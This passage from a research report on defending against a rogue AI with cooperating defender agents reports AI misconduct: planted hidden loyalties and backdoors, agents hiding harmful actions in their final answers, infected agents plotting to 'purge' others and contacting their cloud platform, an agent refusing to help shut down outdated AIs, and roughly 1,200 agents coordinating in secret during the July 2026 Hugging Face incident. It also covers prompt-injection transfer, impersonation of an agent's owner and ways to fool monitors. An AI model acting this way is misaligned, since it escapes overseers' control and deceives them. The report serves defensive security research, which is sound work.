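The researchers then tried to find the loyalty by talking to the models. They collected 30 answers with each of five techniques, including direct questions and prompts that started the model's answer for it. They found nothing without the politician's name, even when they knew what triggered the behaviour, but their best technique succeeded 17% of the time when they had the name. Defenders would have the advantage of knowing whom a disloyal agent would favour. But a 17% success rate is still poor, and the adversary could train a model to respond to a private signal instead of its name.

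The loyalties were also less reliable outside conversations like those in training. An automated auditor given both the politician and the condition triggered them in only 40% to 50% of its conversations. The audits may therefore have failed partly because the loyalties often did not appear, which would also make them less useful to the adversary. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better data could make a loyalty more reliable.

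Checking the training data was more successful. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 sampled conversations from each data mix for how worrying they were. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven given the highest rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three given the highest rating was. These counts are tiny, but a single hit is enough to start an investigation. Only the developer can run this check, so A would have to rely on a signed statement that somebody ran it. Lamerton and Roger also cite research in which harmless-looking data passed on a hidden trait, so an attacker may be able to evade the check.

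*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) covers a wider range of hidden behaviours. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, and not to disclose it when asked. The automated investigator did best with tools that used other models to write a wide variety of prompts. Models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations were harder to audit than those that had learned it from synthetic documents, and further training against disclosure made audits harder still. Defenders won't know which training method an attacker used, so they can't easily tell how much to trust a clean audit.

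### Agents that change sides

An agent might also join the adversary of its own accord, without hidden instructions or planted loyalties. This is hard to test, because a researcher who persuades a model to defect hasn't shown that it would defect unprompted.

Papadopoulos and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. In their trials with hostile goals, agents running Gemini 3 Flash often discussed converting or "purging" the uninfected agents. Some of these conversations were between two agents that had started out clean. In one, an agent declared another agent hostile and proposed that a third help lock it out of the shared code. Compromised defenders could similarly agree to accuse a loyal agent, and every accusation would carry a valid signature. More serious actions were rare, but in one of 20 trials with AI supremacy as the goal, the agents sent requests to the cloud platform they were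 running on.

All of this began with a message that the researchers had optimised to be persuasive, so it is weak evidence that agents would collude unprompted. The unauthorised coordination in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is more worrying in that respect.

Agents might also protect other AI systems out of something like sympathy. Papadopoulos and colleagues also spread a gentler idea, that AI systems may have moral standing and that erasing them is a serious matter. It took hold in models that had rejected AI supremacy, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. When the researchers asked infected agents for advice on shutting down an outdated fleet of AI agents, one declined, citing a covenant in its files under which minds treat one another as having inherent worth.

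The researchers chose that answer as an illustration, so it is little evidence of how often agents would refuse. But defender agents are meant to shut down AIs, and an adversary might sway them more easily by pleading for its life than by demanding allegiance. B could test this before a crisis by running practice shutdowns in which the target pleads.

### Defenders that share a model

If one text can turn copy 412, it may turn other copies too. In the reruns by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that had worked on a Claude or GPT model worked again on the same model at least half the time. At a rate of one half, an adversary that showed one such text to all thousand of B's copies would turn about 500 of them. If the adversary had its own copy of the weights, it could test texts in private until it found one that worked.

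Using different models gives limited protection, because attacks that beat one model often beat others. Of the competition's attacks in the test set, 44 had beaten Claude Opus 4.5. Between 44% and 81% of these also beat each of the other models, whereas no more than 8.5% of ordinary attempts had beaten any model in the competition. One template, with small changes, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Participants could adapt a successful attack for another model, which may have inflated the overlap.

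Attacks on weaker models transferred poorly to stronger ones. None of the attacks that succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A mixed group is therefore well protected against crude attacks, but an attack that works on its strongest member will probably work on many of the others. Anyone designing a vote among agents has to allow for this.

Some defenders may run on the same model as the adversary. Whether that is a reason to distrust them depends on why the adversary is hostile. If its hostility comes from the weights, for example from a planted loyalty, every copy may share it, and a defender's clean record is little reassurance because the situation that triggers the hostility may not have arisen yet. If somebody retrained the adversary or gave it hostile instructions, a defender with the original weights need not share its goals, but it would still share its weaknesses,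 which the adversary could find by studying itself.

Excluding every agent that runs the adversary's model could remove many loyal ones. In the admission example, 970 agents had genuine credentials, and 20 of them were compromised. Suppose 400 of the 970 run the adversary's model and are three times as likely as the others to be compromised. Those 400 would then include about 14 compromised agents and 386 loyal ones, so the group would lose about 28 loyal agents for every compromised one it excluded. The adversary could also exploit such a rule by pretending to run on whatever model most defenders use.

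If an agent runs on the same model as the adversary, that is a good reason to set tighter limits on what it may order and to have a different model review its orders. Excluding the agent makes sense if the developer finds that the unmodified weights caused the adversary's hostility.

### What could reveal a compromised agent

*Behaviour monitoring* looks for signs in what an agent does or writes that it is serving the adversary. The agent's own account of its work is unreliable. When Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out a harmful action in the competition, its final answer met the test's standards for hiding it about 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. In the tests by Lupinacci and colleagues, every model that ran malware from a poisoned document also answered the user's question correctly. Monitors should therefore record the agent's commands and network traffic on a machine that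 the agent can't change.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that an agent's memory file was a better guide to infection than its conversations or its answers to later questions. Infected agents also tended to write about resonance, echoes, mirrors and persistence. A monitor could search for these words, but the adversary could easily avoid them.

The main objection to monitoring is false alarms. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, the guardrail Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe messages but also flagged 11% of safe ones. For illustration, if a monitor with the same error rates watched the agents in the admission example, it would flag about 10 of the 19 compromised agents and 99 of the 902.5 loyal ones, so about nine in ten alarms would be false. The share of false alarms was smaller in Jin's tests because unsafe messages were much more common there.

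A flag can still justify a minor precaution, such as asking for a second opinion before acting on that agent's orders, but not disconnecting the agent. If the defenders disconnected every flagged agent, they would disable about 99 of their own.

*Test tasks* give an agent a chance to misbehave where it can do no harm. A could ask B to assess a decoy server that A knows to be healthy, and see whether B recommends cutting it off. Clean results prove little about rare behaviour. If an agent misbehaves in a share *q* of tests, it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. Thirty clean results rule out, at 95% confidence, only values of *q* above about 10%. Ruling out a *q* of 1% takes 299 clean results. If an agent serves the adversary only when it meets a particular trigger, tests that lack the trigger will not reveal this, however many are run.

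A positive result can also be misleading. When Lamerton and Roger gave their automated auditor all the facts, the ordinary version of the smallest model produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for the version with the planted loyalty. Testers therefore need to run the same tasks on a model they believe has no planted loyalty.

The test also has to reach copy 412's session, because that is where the planted instructions are. A fresh copy of B's agent would pass. A should mix decoys with real requests to the copy whose orders it may have to follow, and make them look alike, so that the copy can't recognise the tests and behave well only then.

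*Interpretability* research tries to understand a model from the values it computes internally. One simple tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each internal value by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + ... + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

Here the *h* values come from the model, and researchers choose the *w* values to make the score high in known examples of treachery and low in normal ones. Lamerton and Roger cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which such probes detected planted backdoors. They also cite an audit by Marks and colleagues in which interpretability tools could recover a hidden objective, while direct questions succeeded 0% of the time under realistic conditions.

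It remains an open question whether this works on a model trained to resist it. A probe also needs access to the model's internal activations, which B's company won't give to A. B could run the probe and send A the score, but an adversary in control of B's server could send a false one. To prevent this, the probe would have to run in protected hardware, with its hash in the attestation report.

*Review by a different model* is the easiest method to set up, since A only needs a second model to check B's order before A acts on it. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded with poisoned training data, and the warned agents talked their partners out of a virus, which suggests that one model can notice problems in another's material.

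But a reviewer that reads the text that fooled B may be fooled by it too. The competition's results suggest a risk of 44% to 81% for texts that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, depending on the reviewer's model. The reviewer should therefore never see the documents B read. A could give it only B's order, in a fixed format with no free text, and A's own logs. The adversary would then have to tamper with A's logs as well as B's to deceive the reviewer. The reviewer couldn't examine B's evidence, though, and would probably reject some correct orders because A's logs didn't yet show the infection.

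## What happened when AI agents had to recognise each other

In three well-documented cases in 2026, AI agents had to work out who was writing to them without the certificates or attestation reports described above. One was an experiment, one was a leak on a public website, and one was an attack by misbehaving agents. None involved defender agents, so they are only indirect evidence about a rogue-AI crisis, but they show what agents rely on when they have no proper way to authenticate a sender.

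### An impostor with the owner's name

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran six AI agents for two weeks while twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail. Each agent ran on OpenClaw in its own virtual machine, had an email account and kept its memory in files. It could run commands and rewrite its own instructions. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and had authority over it. Both owners and strangers wrote to the agents by email and on Discord, a chat service, so the agents had to tell them apart.

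Each Discord user has a display name, which they can change at any time, and a permanent numeric user ID. A researcher who didn't own the agent Ash asked it for private information, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner, and tried again in the same channel. Ash detected that the user ID hadn't changed and refused again.

The researcher, still using the name "Chris", then opened a new private channel with Ash. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there, in which it had marked this user as suspicious. It accepted the researcher as its owner based on the display name and the tone of the messages. On the researcher's orders, it deleted the files containing its memory, tool settings and character description. The researcher also changed the agent's name and reassigned administrative access.

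In the first channel, Ash had only compared a user's messages with that user's own earlier ones. This can show that two messages have the same author, but not that the author is the owner. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user ID into the agent's standing instructions, which they expect to solve part of the problem. But Ash could edit its own instructions, so if someone talked it into replacing the ID, it would treat that person as its owner in every later session. For a defender agent, ordinary code should check the operator's key at the start of each session, and the model should have no way to change that key.

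The case doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed. Several researchers tried to pose as the owner and failed before one found the gap, and the study looked for examples of failure without measuring their rate.

After the two weeks, a researcher used the same trick to tell Ash about an invented emergency in which a named man was trying to hurt people. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole mailing list, and several recipients asked about it within minutes. The emails came from Ash's account, so checking the sender would not have shown that the accusation was false. Similarly, someone posing as an employee of company B could get B's agent to send company A a false warning with a valid signature. A's safety therefore depends partly on how well B's agent recognises B's own people.

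### Asking a stolen account whether it has been stolen

In a different test, a researcher emailed the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, from his own address. He claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Neither agent believed him. They messaged Andy's Discord account to check, and Andy replied that he was still himself.

The agents were right, but their check did not change the odds of a theft, because a thief in control of the account would have given the same reply. Doug and Mira also took each other's agreement as support, although both relied on the same account.

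The researcher then offered other proof, such as a photograph. Doug answered, "You're offering authentication methods you control." The reasoning is sound, but it would also have shut out the real Andy if he had lost his accounts. Defender agents could easily face the same problem. If A's agent hears that someone has stolen B's key, it needs a way to contact B that doesn't depend on that key, such as a telephone number the two companies exchanged earlier. Asking B's agent to sign a denial wouldn't help, because the thief could sign one too.

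In many of the study's other tests, nobody had to impersonate the owner, because the agents did most of what strangers asked if it looked harmless. Ash gave one stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. An identity check protects an agent only if what each party may do depends on the result.

A researcher tried to claim authority over an agent by formatting text as system commands, including tags that announced an administrator's override. The agent dismissed more than 14 variations. But he was asking for things like instructions for starting a car without its key, which the model might have refused anyway, so this is weak evidence that the agent would ignore a false tag on an order that seemed reasonable.

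The agents also recognised people by their behaviour. The same researcher asked both Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. After both agents posted work summaries, Doug warned Mira, without being told to, that the researcher was trying the same approach on both of them, and they agreed to be more careful. Defender agents could usefully exchange such warnings, but the warnings can be wrong. An agent outside the study put Ash on a public list of offenders for stealing a password, although the person who owned the email had sent Ash the password and asked it to delete the email.

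### Moltbook's exposed tokens

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, identified its users by bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers found a database key within minutes in code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key is harmless if the database has rules that limit what it can access, but Moltbook's database had none. Anyone could read the tokens of about 1.5 million agents and private messages, some of which contained passwords for other services.

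Anyone could also change the site's contents, which the researchers proved by editing an existing post. They contacted the site's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January 2026. The team secured the tokens by 23:29 and the last exposed tables by 01:00 the next day. 404 Media reported that the flaw let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the flaw independently.

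Wiz showed that impersonation was possible but didn't report that anyone had done it. Nobody could rule it out from the site's records, because outsiders had been able to edit them. Wiz concluded that every post, vote and reputation score from the period was open to doubt.

The agents had no way to check who was behind an account, so the mistake wasn't theirs. They relied on the site, which had exposed its secrets. A voucher takeover is probably the hardest attack against a careful certificate authority, but Moltbook was careless, and the attack required only a web browser. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* notes that such mistakes make impersonation possible on a large scale. Moltbook kept everyone's tokens in one table, so a thief could take them all at once, whereas stealing private keys from 1,000 separate machines would mean breaking into each one.

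Public-key cryptography would have prevented much of this. If Moltbook had stored only a public key for each agent, and each agent had signed its posts, someone who read the database could not have used it to forge a signature. Storing only the hashes of long random tokens would also have worked. Neither method would have stopped an attacker who could write to the database, because that attacker could put a new public key or hash under an agent's name. A directory of defender agents therefore also needs a transparency log, or its users need their own copies of the keys.

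Moltbook also had a check that was supposed to link each agent to a person by requiring its owner to publish a post on the social network X. According to Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare*, the owners of just over 16,000 accounts, about 1%, had done so. O'Reilly had also tricked Grok, X's chatbot, into creating and verifying a Moltbook account, presumably by getting it to publish the required text. Such a check shows that an account published certain words, but not that its owner meant to register an agent.

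Moltbook also didn't check that its agents were AIs. Fortune (2026) quotes Gal Nagli of Wiz as saying that the site "was largely humans operating fleets of bots". Wiz found about 17,000 owners behind the 1.5 million accounts, but that doesn't show who wrote the posts. This matters less for defender agents than it may seem, because A's agent needs to know which operator answers for an order, and a person at B who types the order can answer for it as well as B's agent can.

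O'Reilly's most useful warning was that agents on Moltbook trusted their own earlier posts when they read them back. An attacker with a stolen token could publish instructions under an agent's name, and the agent would later read them as its own. This would plant a false memory, a different problem from the loss of a true memory in Ash's new session. B's agent should therefore sign its notes with a key that only its own software can reach, and check the signatures when it reads them back. This would stop an outsider from adding notes, but not a prompt injection that gets the agent to write them itself.

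The stolen tokens would keep working after Moltbook repaired the database unless it also replaced them. O'Reilly pointed out that replacing them would lock out every agent whose owner had left no other contact, and he assumed that the site had not done it.

### Names on an unauthorised message board

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also faced the problem of recognising one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best account. Its authors, from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. About 1,200 agents used the board, nearly all of them copies of an unreleased research model or of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had meant these agents to stay isolated from one another.

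The agents chose their own names, often based on their tasks, and put these names in the text of each message. Nothing stopped an agent from using another's name. The investigators compared the messages with records of what each agent had done and found that, apart from some mix-ups, a name usually belonged to a single agent. Identifying agents by name worked for several days, probably because most of them had the same goal and little to gain by lying to one another.

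One agent handed over its research to another because of an unsupported claim. About ten hours after the board began, a newcomer announced that it had the same task as the agent that had started the board, and more of its computing budget left. The founder sent the newcomer its notes and let it take over. The account mentions no attempt to check the claim. The newcomer then sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Its claim was true, but an impostor could also have taken over the research with one unsigned message.

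Trouble began early on 13 July. One agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action it had not intended. Another considered whether an agent was impersonating others on purpose, and observed that "names can be posted by anyone". An agent called CDA23, which was coordinating much of the activity that day, then published a public key for Ed25519, a common signature algorithm. It announced that, because of the spoofing, future orders to go ahead would need a signature.

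Under the scheme, an agent posted its public key with its name, then added a signature to the end of each message it wanted to authenticate. About an hour after the accidental impersonation, another agent reported that it had verified CDA23's signature and checked two later signed messages. A third agent made a key pair and decided to sign only its most important orders and acknowledgements. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages.

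That is about 0.7% of the roughly 63,000 messages on the board, not counting shared files. The percentage makes signing look rarer than it was, because signing began on the last day the investigators studied, after many of the agents had stopped running. The counts are approximate because the investigators relied on AI agents to go through most of the material, and those agents made errors. The investigators also didn't find the reasoning of the agent that introduced signing, so its motives are partly a guess.

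At least one agent considered whether to verify the signature on an order, but only noted who seemed to have signed it before going ahead. It then reported that it had acted on a signed order. Any agent that read the report would naturally assume that somebody had checked the signature, so an unverified order could gain credibility as it spread.

Checking a signature correctly still left gaps that the handshake described earlier would have closed. The format had no separate field for a nonce or a recipient, so anyone could have replayed a signed "go ahead" or sent it to a different reader, unless the signer had put the time and the intended reader in the text.

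### Trust on first use

CDA23's scheme also depended on the other agents accepting a key from a stranger. No certificate authority had confirmed whose key it was, so they accepted the first key that appeared under the name and checked later messages against it. This is called trust on first use, and SSH, the usual program for logging in to a remote server, often relies on it. On the first connection, SSH shows the user a hash of the server's public key and asks whether to continue. It then saves the key and warns the user if the server ever presents a different one.

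Trust on first use makes it hard to take over an existing relationship, because after the first contact an impostor needs the agent's private key, not just its name. But it gives no protection at the first contact. If an impostor had published a key as CDA23 before the real CDA23 did, the other agents would have accepted the impostor's orders, and the real agent's key would have looked like the forgery. Pinning the key in advance avoids this.

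The risk grows with the number of first contacts. Suppose A's agent meets 50 agents for the first time during an attack, and the adversary has an independent 2% chance of getting in first each time. The chance that A's agent saves at least one false key is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

A changed key is also hard to interpret. B may have replaced it after a theft, B's agent may have restarted and lost the old one, or an impostor may be using a different key. If A's agent rejects every new key, it will permanently lose some allies, but accepting them all means the saved key gives no protection. The adversary could also erase A's saved keys by crashing its agent, if they are held only in the agent's memory. The agent would then have to treat every later contact as a first contact, much as Ash had to start afresh in the private channel. The keys should therefore be stored where they survive a restart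 and the model can't edit them.

A patient adversary can create identities long before a crisis, use the same keys consistently, and behave well, without having to interfere with a first contact. Like a DID without credentials, a saved key shows only that its holder is the same as before, not that any operator takes responsibility for it.

Defenders can still use the method sensibly if they start before a crisis. Their agents could contact one another once and save the keys, and staff at each company could then compare the keys' hashes by telephone. After that, A no longer has to assume that the first contact was genuine.

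### Signatures among allies and enemies

Nobody had asked the agents on the message board to authenticate anything, yet when a false name caused trouble, some of them created keys, published them and checked one another's signatures within hours. This is encouraging for defenders, because defender agents that lost contact with their certificate authorities could probably do the same. They might not need much help with the cryptography, but they would need people or a surviving trusted channel to confirm which keys belonged to which agents.

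An OpenAI researcher said the company had trained its models to work with other agents in some situations, so their cooperation was not entirely spontaneous. The impersonation that prompted the signatures was an accident, and no determined impostor is known to have attacked the scheme afterwards. The unchecked signature also resembles the one-way authentication that two older models agreed to in the tests by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues. More capable models may need less help designing a check, but they can still skip it.

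These agents used signatures to coordinate activity that OpenAI had not authorised, and every valid signature came from an agent that defenders would have wanted to stop. An agent's ability to make keys and follow a signing protocol is therefore not evidence that it is friendly. A's agent has to check who certified the key and whether that party answers to an operator A's agent knows.

An adversary may find authentication easier than the defenders do. It can give all its copies the same root key before they spread, and it doesn't have to persuade rival companies or protect trade secrets from them. If the defenders posted false orders in its name to slow it down, copies that checked signatures would ignore those orders.

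However, the adversary's keys are open to the same attacks as anyone else's. Defenders who captured a machine holding one of the adversary's signing keys could give orders to its other copies until those copies stopped accepting the key. Signatures could also help defenders link intrusions. If messages signed with the same private key turned up on two hacked networks, the same party was probably behind both, although the key alone wouldn't identify that party.

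## Joint decisions, revocation and fallback during an attack

Suppose company B discovers that the adversary has copied the private key of one of B's defender agents. The agent's credential remains valid until it expires, so B has to revoke it by announcing that nobody should accept it. The other operators have to receive the announcement, believe it and act on it while the adversary attacks the networks that carry it.

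### Lists, live checks and short lifetimes

Web certificate authorities have long used two ways to revoke certificates. One is a revocation list, a signed file of withdrawn certificates that verifiers download from time to time. The other is a live status check, usually made through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the verifier asks the authority about one certificate just before relying on it.

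An adversary can defeat both by blocking A's connection to the authority, which leaves A's agent with an old list or no answer. If the agent accepts the credential anyway, the thief gets in, but if it refuses every credential it can't check, it also shuts out its allies.

Browsers mostly chose to let users connect. According to *The Slow Death of OCSP*, a newsletter article quoted on a forum, they either skipped live checks or ran them in a way that added no security. Helme explains in *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025* that strict checking was unpopular because it made a website's availability depend on a server the site's owner didn't control. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, answered about twelve billion checks a day before it turned the service off in August 2025, and it now publishes only lists of revoked certificates.

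*OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason for the change, since the authority could see which sites people visited. Live checks would create a similar problem for defenders, because an adversary that took over the status server could see which agents were contacting one another.

A third approach is to issue credentials that expire so soon that nobody needs to revoke them. Web industry rules already exempt certificates valid for seven days or less from revocation requirements, according to a forum thread called *What's the future of OCSP stapling?*. Seven days would be far too long for a stolen defender credential to stay valid. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests five minutes. However, *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) found that the Agent2Agent protocol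 doesn't enforce expiry and some tokens stay valid for hours.

A thief who uses a stolen one-hour credential ten times a second can make 36,000 requests before it expires. Shorter lifetimes limit this misuse, but they also make the defenders depend more on the issuer. If the issuer goes down for six hours, every loyal agent with a one-hour credential is locked out within the first hour and stays locked out until the issuer returns. The table assumes that agents renew their credentials halfway through the lifetime.

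| Lifetime | Requests a thief can make at ten a second | Longest outage that every loyal agent survives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3,000 | 2.5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 30 minutes |
| 12 hours | 432,000 | 6 hours |
| 6 days | 5,184,000 | 3 days |

The adversary can choose which weakness to exploit. If lifetimes are short, it can flood the issuer with traffic instead of stealing keys.

Limiting the number of uses improves this trade-off. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, simulated an agent that makes 100 requests per time step and keeps going after its credential is revoked. With a credential lifetime of 60 steps, the agent made 6,000 unauthorised requests. When the authority pushed out the revocation at once, with a network delay of five steps, it made 500. With a credential limited to 50 uses, it made 50. The simulation adds little, since these figures follow directly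 from the formulas, but the principle is sound because a use limit caps the number of unauthorised requests however fast a thief makes them.

B's agent could therefore carry a credential that lasts twelve hours but covers only 20 orders. It would stay valid through a six-hour outage of the issuer, and a thief could give only 20 orders instead of 432,000. The verifier has to count the orders, because a thief can't be trusted to do it. If fifty operators each counted separately, the thief could give 20 orders to each, or 1,000 in all, which is still far fewer than 432,000.

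### Revocations that arrive but don't take effect

Delivering a revocation doesn't guarantee that anybody enforces it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this with eight gateways, which are programs that decide which of an agent's requests may reach a tool. Two receivers accepted revocations from the issuer, and each passed them on to four gateways. The researchers then blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways.

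That receiver confirmed that it had received the revocation and stored it safely, so the delivery looked successful to the issuer. But its four gateways kept accepting the revoked credential and let through 112 of 225 requests. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and on a second set of machines. The researchers had assigned those 112 requests to the cut-off gateways, so the share doesn't measure how often such failures happen. In another test, an AI agent chose its own requests after the revocation. The gateways let through 344 requests while the link was blocked, and 145 of those changed files or databases. They refused all 31 requests the agent made when the link was working.

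B should therefore treat a credential as revoked only when every gateway has confirmed that it is refusing the credential. Liu and colleagues also want independent evidence that no further requests took effect. They acknowledge that no protocol can inform an unreachable gateway.

An agent may also have passed on its authority before it was revoked. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that a credential may already have been used to create other credentials or to start a job that no longer checks it. Revoking the original leaves those credentials valid and the job running. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this problem "largely unsolved" for credentials that agents can pass on without contacting the issuer. To stop a block that B ordered, C's agent needs a record of which orders depend on B's credential.

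Some of these problems are fairly easy to fix. Because a revocation list is signed, defender agents could safely pass the latest one to one another with their ordinary messages. The adversary would then have to block all of A's connections to keep A from getting it. Each list should include a number and the time when the next one is due. If list 419 is due at 14:10 and doesn't arrive, A's agent knows that it may be missing recent revocations. It can then accept warnings and orders that are easy to undo, and refuse everything else until a new list arrives.

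### Revocation as a weapon

An adversary can also use revocation to remove loyal agents. It could take over the authority, but it might only need to deceive the authority's staff. In 2017 the journalist Hanno Böck made a fake private key for a certificate of his own and reported the key as leaked. Symantec, then a major certificate authority, revoked the certificate without noticing that the key didn't match, though another authority, Comodo, did notice.

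Automatic revocation makes this easier. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists events that should lead an operator to revoke an agent's credential, including leaked credentials, poisoned memory, unusual patterns of requests and detected prompt injections. These triggers are sensible, but the adversary can set some of them off. It could get the credentials of all B's agents revoked by sending them crude injections that the detector flags, even if the agents recognise and ignore them.

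Operators can protect themselves by separating suspension from revocation. A suspended agent could still send warnings but not give orders, and its operator's staff could restore it quickly. Permanent revocation would require those staff to confirm it over a separate channel. If an agent were wrongly suspended, the defenders would then lose some of its help for an hour rather than lose the agent permanently.

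The group should also limit how many agents anyone can suspend at once. For example, if it suspended more than a tenth of its members within an hour, further suspensions could require human approval. This would slow the response to a real mass compromise, so the threshold has to balance that risk against the risk of wrongful mass suspensions.

B's own staff should be able to suspend B's agents immediately. Accusations from other operators need more support, because a compromised agent can sign a false one. If up to *f* agents in the group may be hostile, a suspension should require accusations from at least *f* + 1 agents, so that at least one accuser is loyal, though that accuser may still be mistaken.

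### Agreement when some agents lie

Some decisions work only if everyone takes them together. If ten internet providers have to block the adversary's traffic and only five do, the adversary sends it through the other five. A hostile agent can cause such a split by telling half the providers that the block starts now and the other half that it's cancelled.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a problem for an army in which some generals are traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. A method that achieves this even when some members lie is called Byzantine agreement.

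Three agents can't reliably reach a joint decision without signatures if one of them is hostile. For example, C's agent might tell A's and B's agents either to block a network or to leave it alone, and those two agents would then compare the instructions they received.

- If C is loyal and orders both to block, a hostile B can tell A that C said to leave the network alone.
- If C is hostile, it can tell A to block and B to leave the network alone, and a loyal B reports its order truthfully.

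A receives the same two messages whether B or C is hostile, so it has to obey C's order in case C is loyal. B has to obey C for the same reason. If C is hostile and sends them opposite orders, the two loyal agents do opposite things.

Lamport and colleagues extended this argument to larger groups. Without signatures, *n* agents can reach agreement despite *f* hostile ones only if:

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

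Signatures expose a commander who gives conflicting orders. If C signs "block" for A and "leave it alone" for B, A and B can exchange the signed orders and see that C lied. They can then follow a rule fixed in advance, such as doing nothing. With signatures, loyal agents can agree on one sender's order however many others are hostile. In a vote, the loyal agents must also outnumber the hostile ones for their view to win, which requires 2*f* + 1 agents if *f* are hostile. Lamport's note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport) gives the same number for agreement with signatures.

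This advantage depends on knowing the longest time a message can take, because an agent has to know when to stop waiting for another signed order that might contradict the one it has. If a message takes at most *μ* seconds to prepare and deliver, and the agents' clocks differ by at most *τ* seconds, the agent must wait *k*(*μ* + *τ*) seconds for a message with *k* signatures. With three hostile agents, a message can need four signatures, so if *μ* is two and *τ* is one, the wait is 12 seconds.

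An adversary that controls part of the network can delay messages for as long as it likes. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer showed in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988) that when agents can't rely on a known limit to delays, a group needs 3*f* + 1 agents to tolerate *f* compromised ones, even if they sign their messages.

If *f* agents may stay silent, the group can't wait for more than *n* − *f* votes, so the quorum, the number of agents that must agree before the group acts, can be at most *n* − *f*. Any two groups of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* members. If all the shared members were hostile, they could vote for opposite decisions in the two groups. At most *f* agents are hostile, so preventing this requires *n* − 2*f* to be greater than *f*, which gives *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

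| Message delays | Agents needed without signatures | Agents needed for a vote with signatures | Hostile agents that ten can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known maximum | 3*f* + 1 | 2*f* + 1 | 3 without signatures, 4 with them |
| Unpredictable | 3*f* + 1 | 3*f* + 1 | 3 |

Defenders should plan for unpredictable delays. The protocols by Dwork and colleagues never let two loyal agents reach different decisions, however late messages arrive, but the agents may reach no decision until the network is stable. An adversary may therefore block a vote for as long as it can disrupt the network, so each operator needs a list of actions its agents may take without a vote.

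Signatures are still necessary when delays are unpredictable. Even the version for unsigned messages assumes that the receiver knows who sent each one. Without authentication, one impostor could vote under a thousand names. For the same reason, B's thousand copies should share one vote.

### Ten agents, six with the same model

A group of ten agents, each from a different operator, can tolerate three hostile members if it requires seven votes to act. Any two sets of seven voters share at least four members, so at least one shared member is loyal and won't vote for conflicting decisions.

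Now suppose six of the ten agents run on the same base model, which the adversary can subvert with one text. The four loyal agents can't reach seven votes, so the group can't act without the adversary's consent. The six also need only one loyal agent's vote to pass a false order. They could deceive one loyal agent into approving a block and another into approving the opposite, producing two conflicting decisions with seven votes each.

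Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of being compromised by the adversary, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the agents are compromised independently, the chance that at least four of the ten are compromised is about 1.3%. If the six that share a model are always compromised together, the chance rises to about 10%, nearly eight times as high.

Copies of a model may not all react to a text in the same way. If the text had an independent 50% chance of compromising each of the six copies, roughly the lowest rate in the reruns by Dziemian and colleagues, it would compromise at least four of them 34% of the time, which alone would exceed the limit of three.

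The cautious solution is to count the six as one voter. The group then has five voters, can tolerate one hostile voter, and needs four votes. That is much weaker than ten agents seemed to be, but more realistic. Tolerating six hostile agents with one vote each would take 3 × 6 + 1 = 19 agents, and the other 13 would need different models. Even that may not be enough, because attacks that work on one model often work on others. Agents that share a cloud provider or a software library can also fail together, so operators should count those groups too.

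### Votes by language models

The proofs assume that loyal agents follow the procedure exactly, but language models often don't. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on one number. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number. Each round, the agents proposed numbers with reasons and voted on whether to stop.

Only 41.6% of 600 runs without hostile agents ended with all agents agreeing on one agent's starting number. The larger model, with 14 billion parameters, succeeded in 67.4% of runs, and the smaller one in 15.8%. Groups of 16 did worse than groups of four. Warning the larger model that some agents might be hostile reduced its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were hostile.

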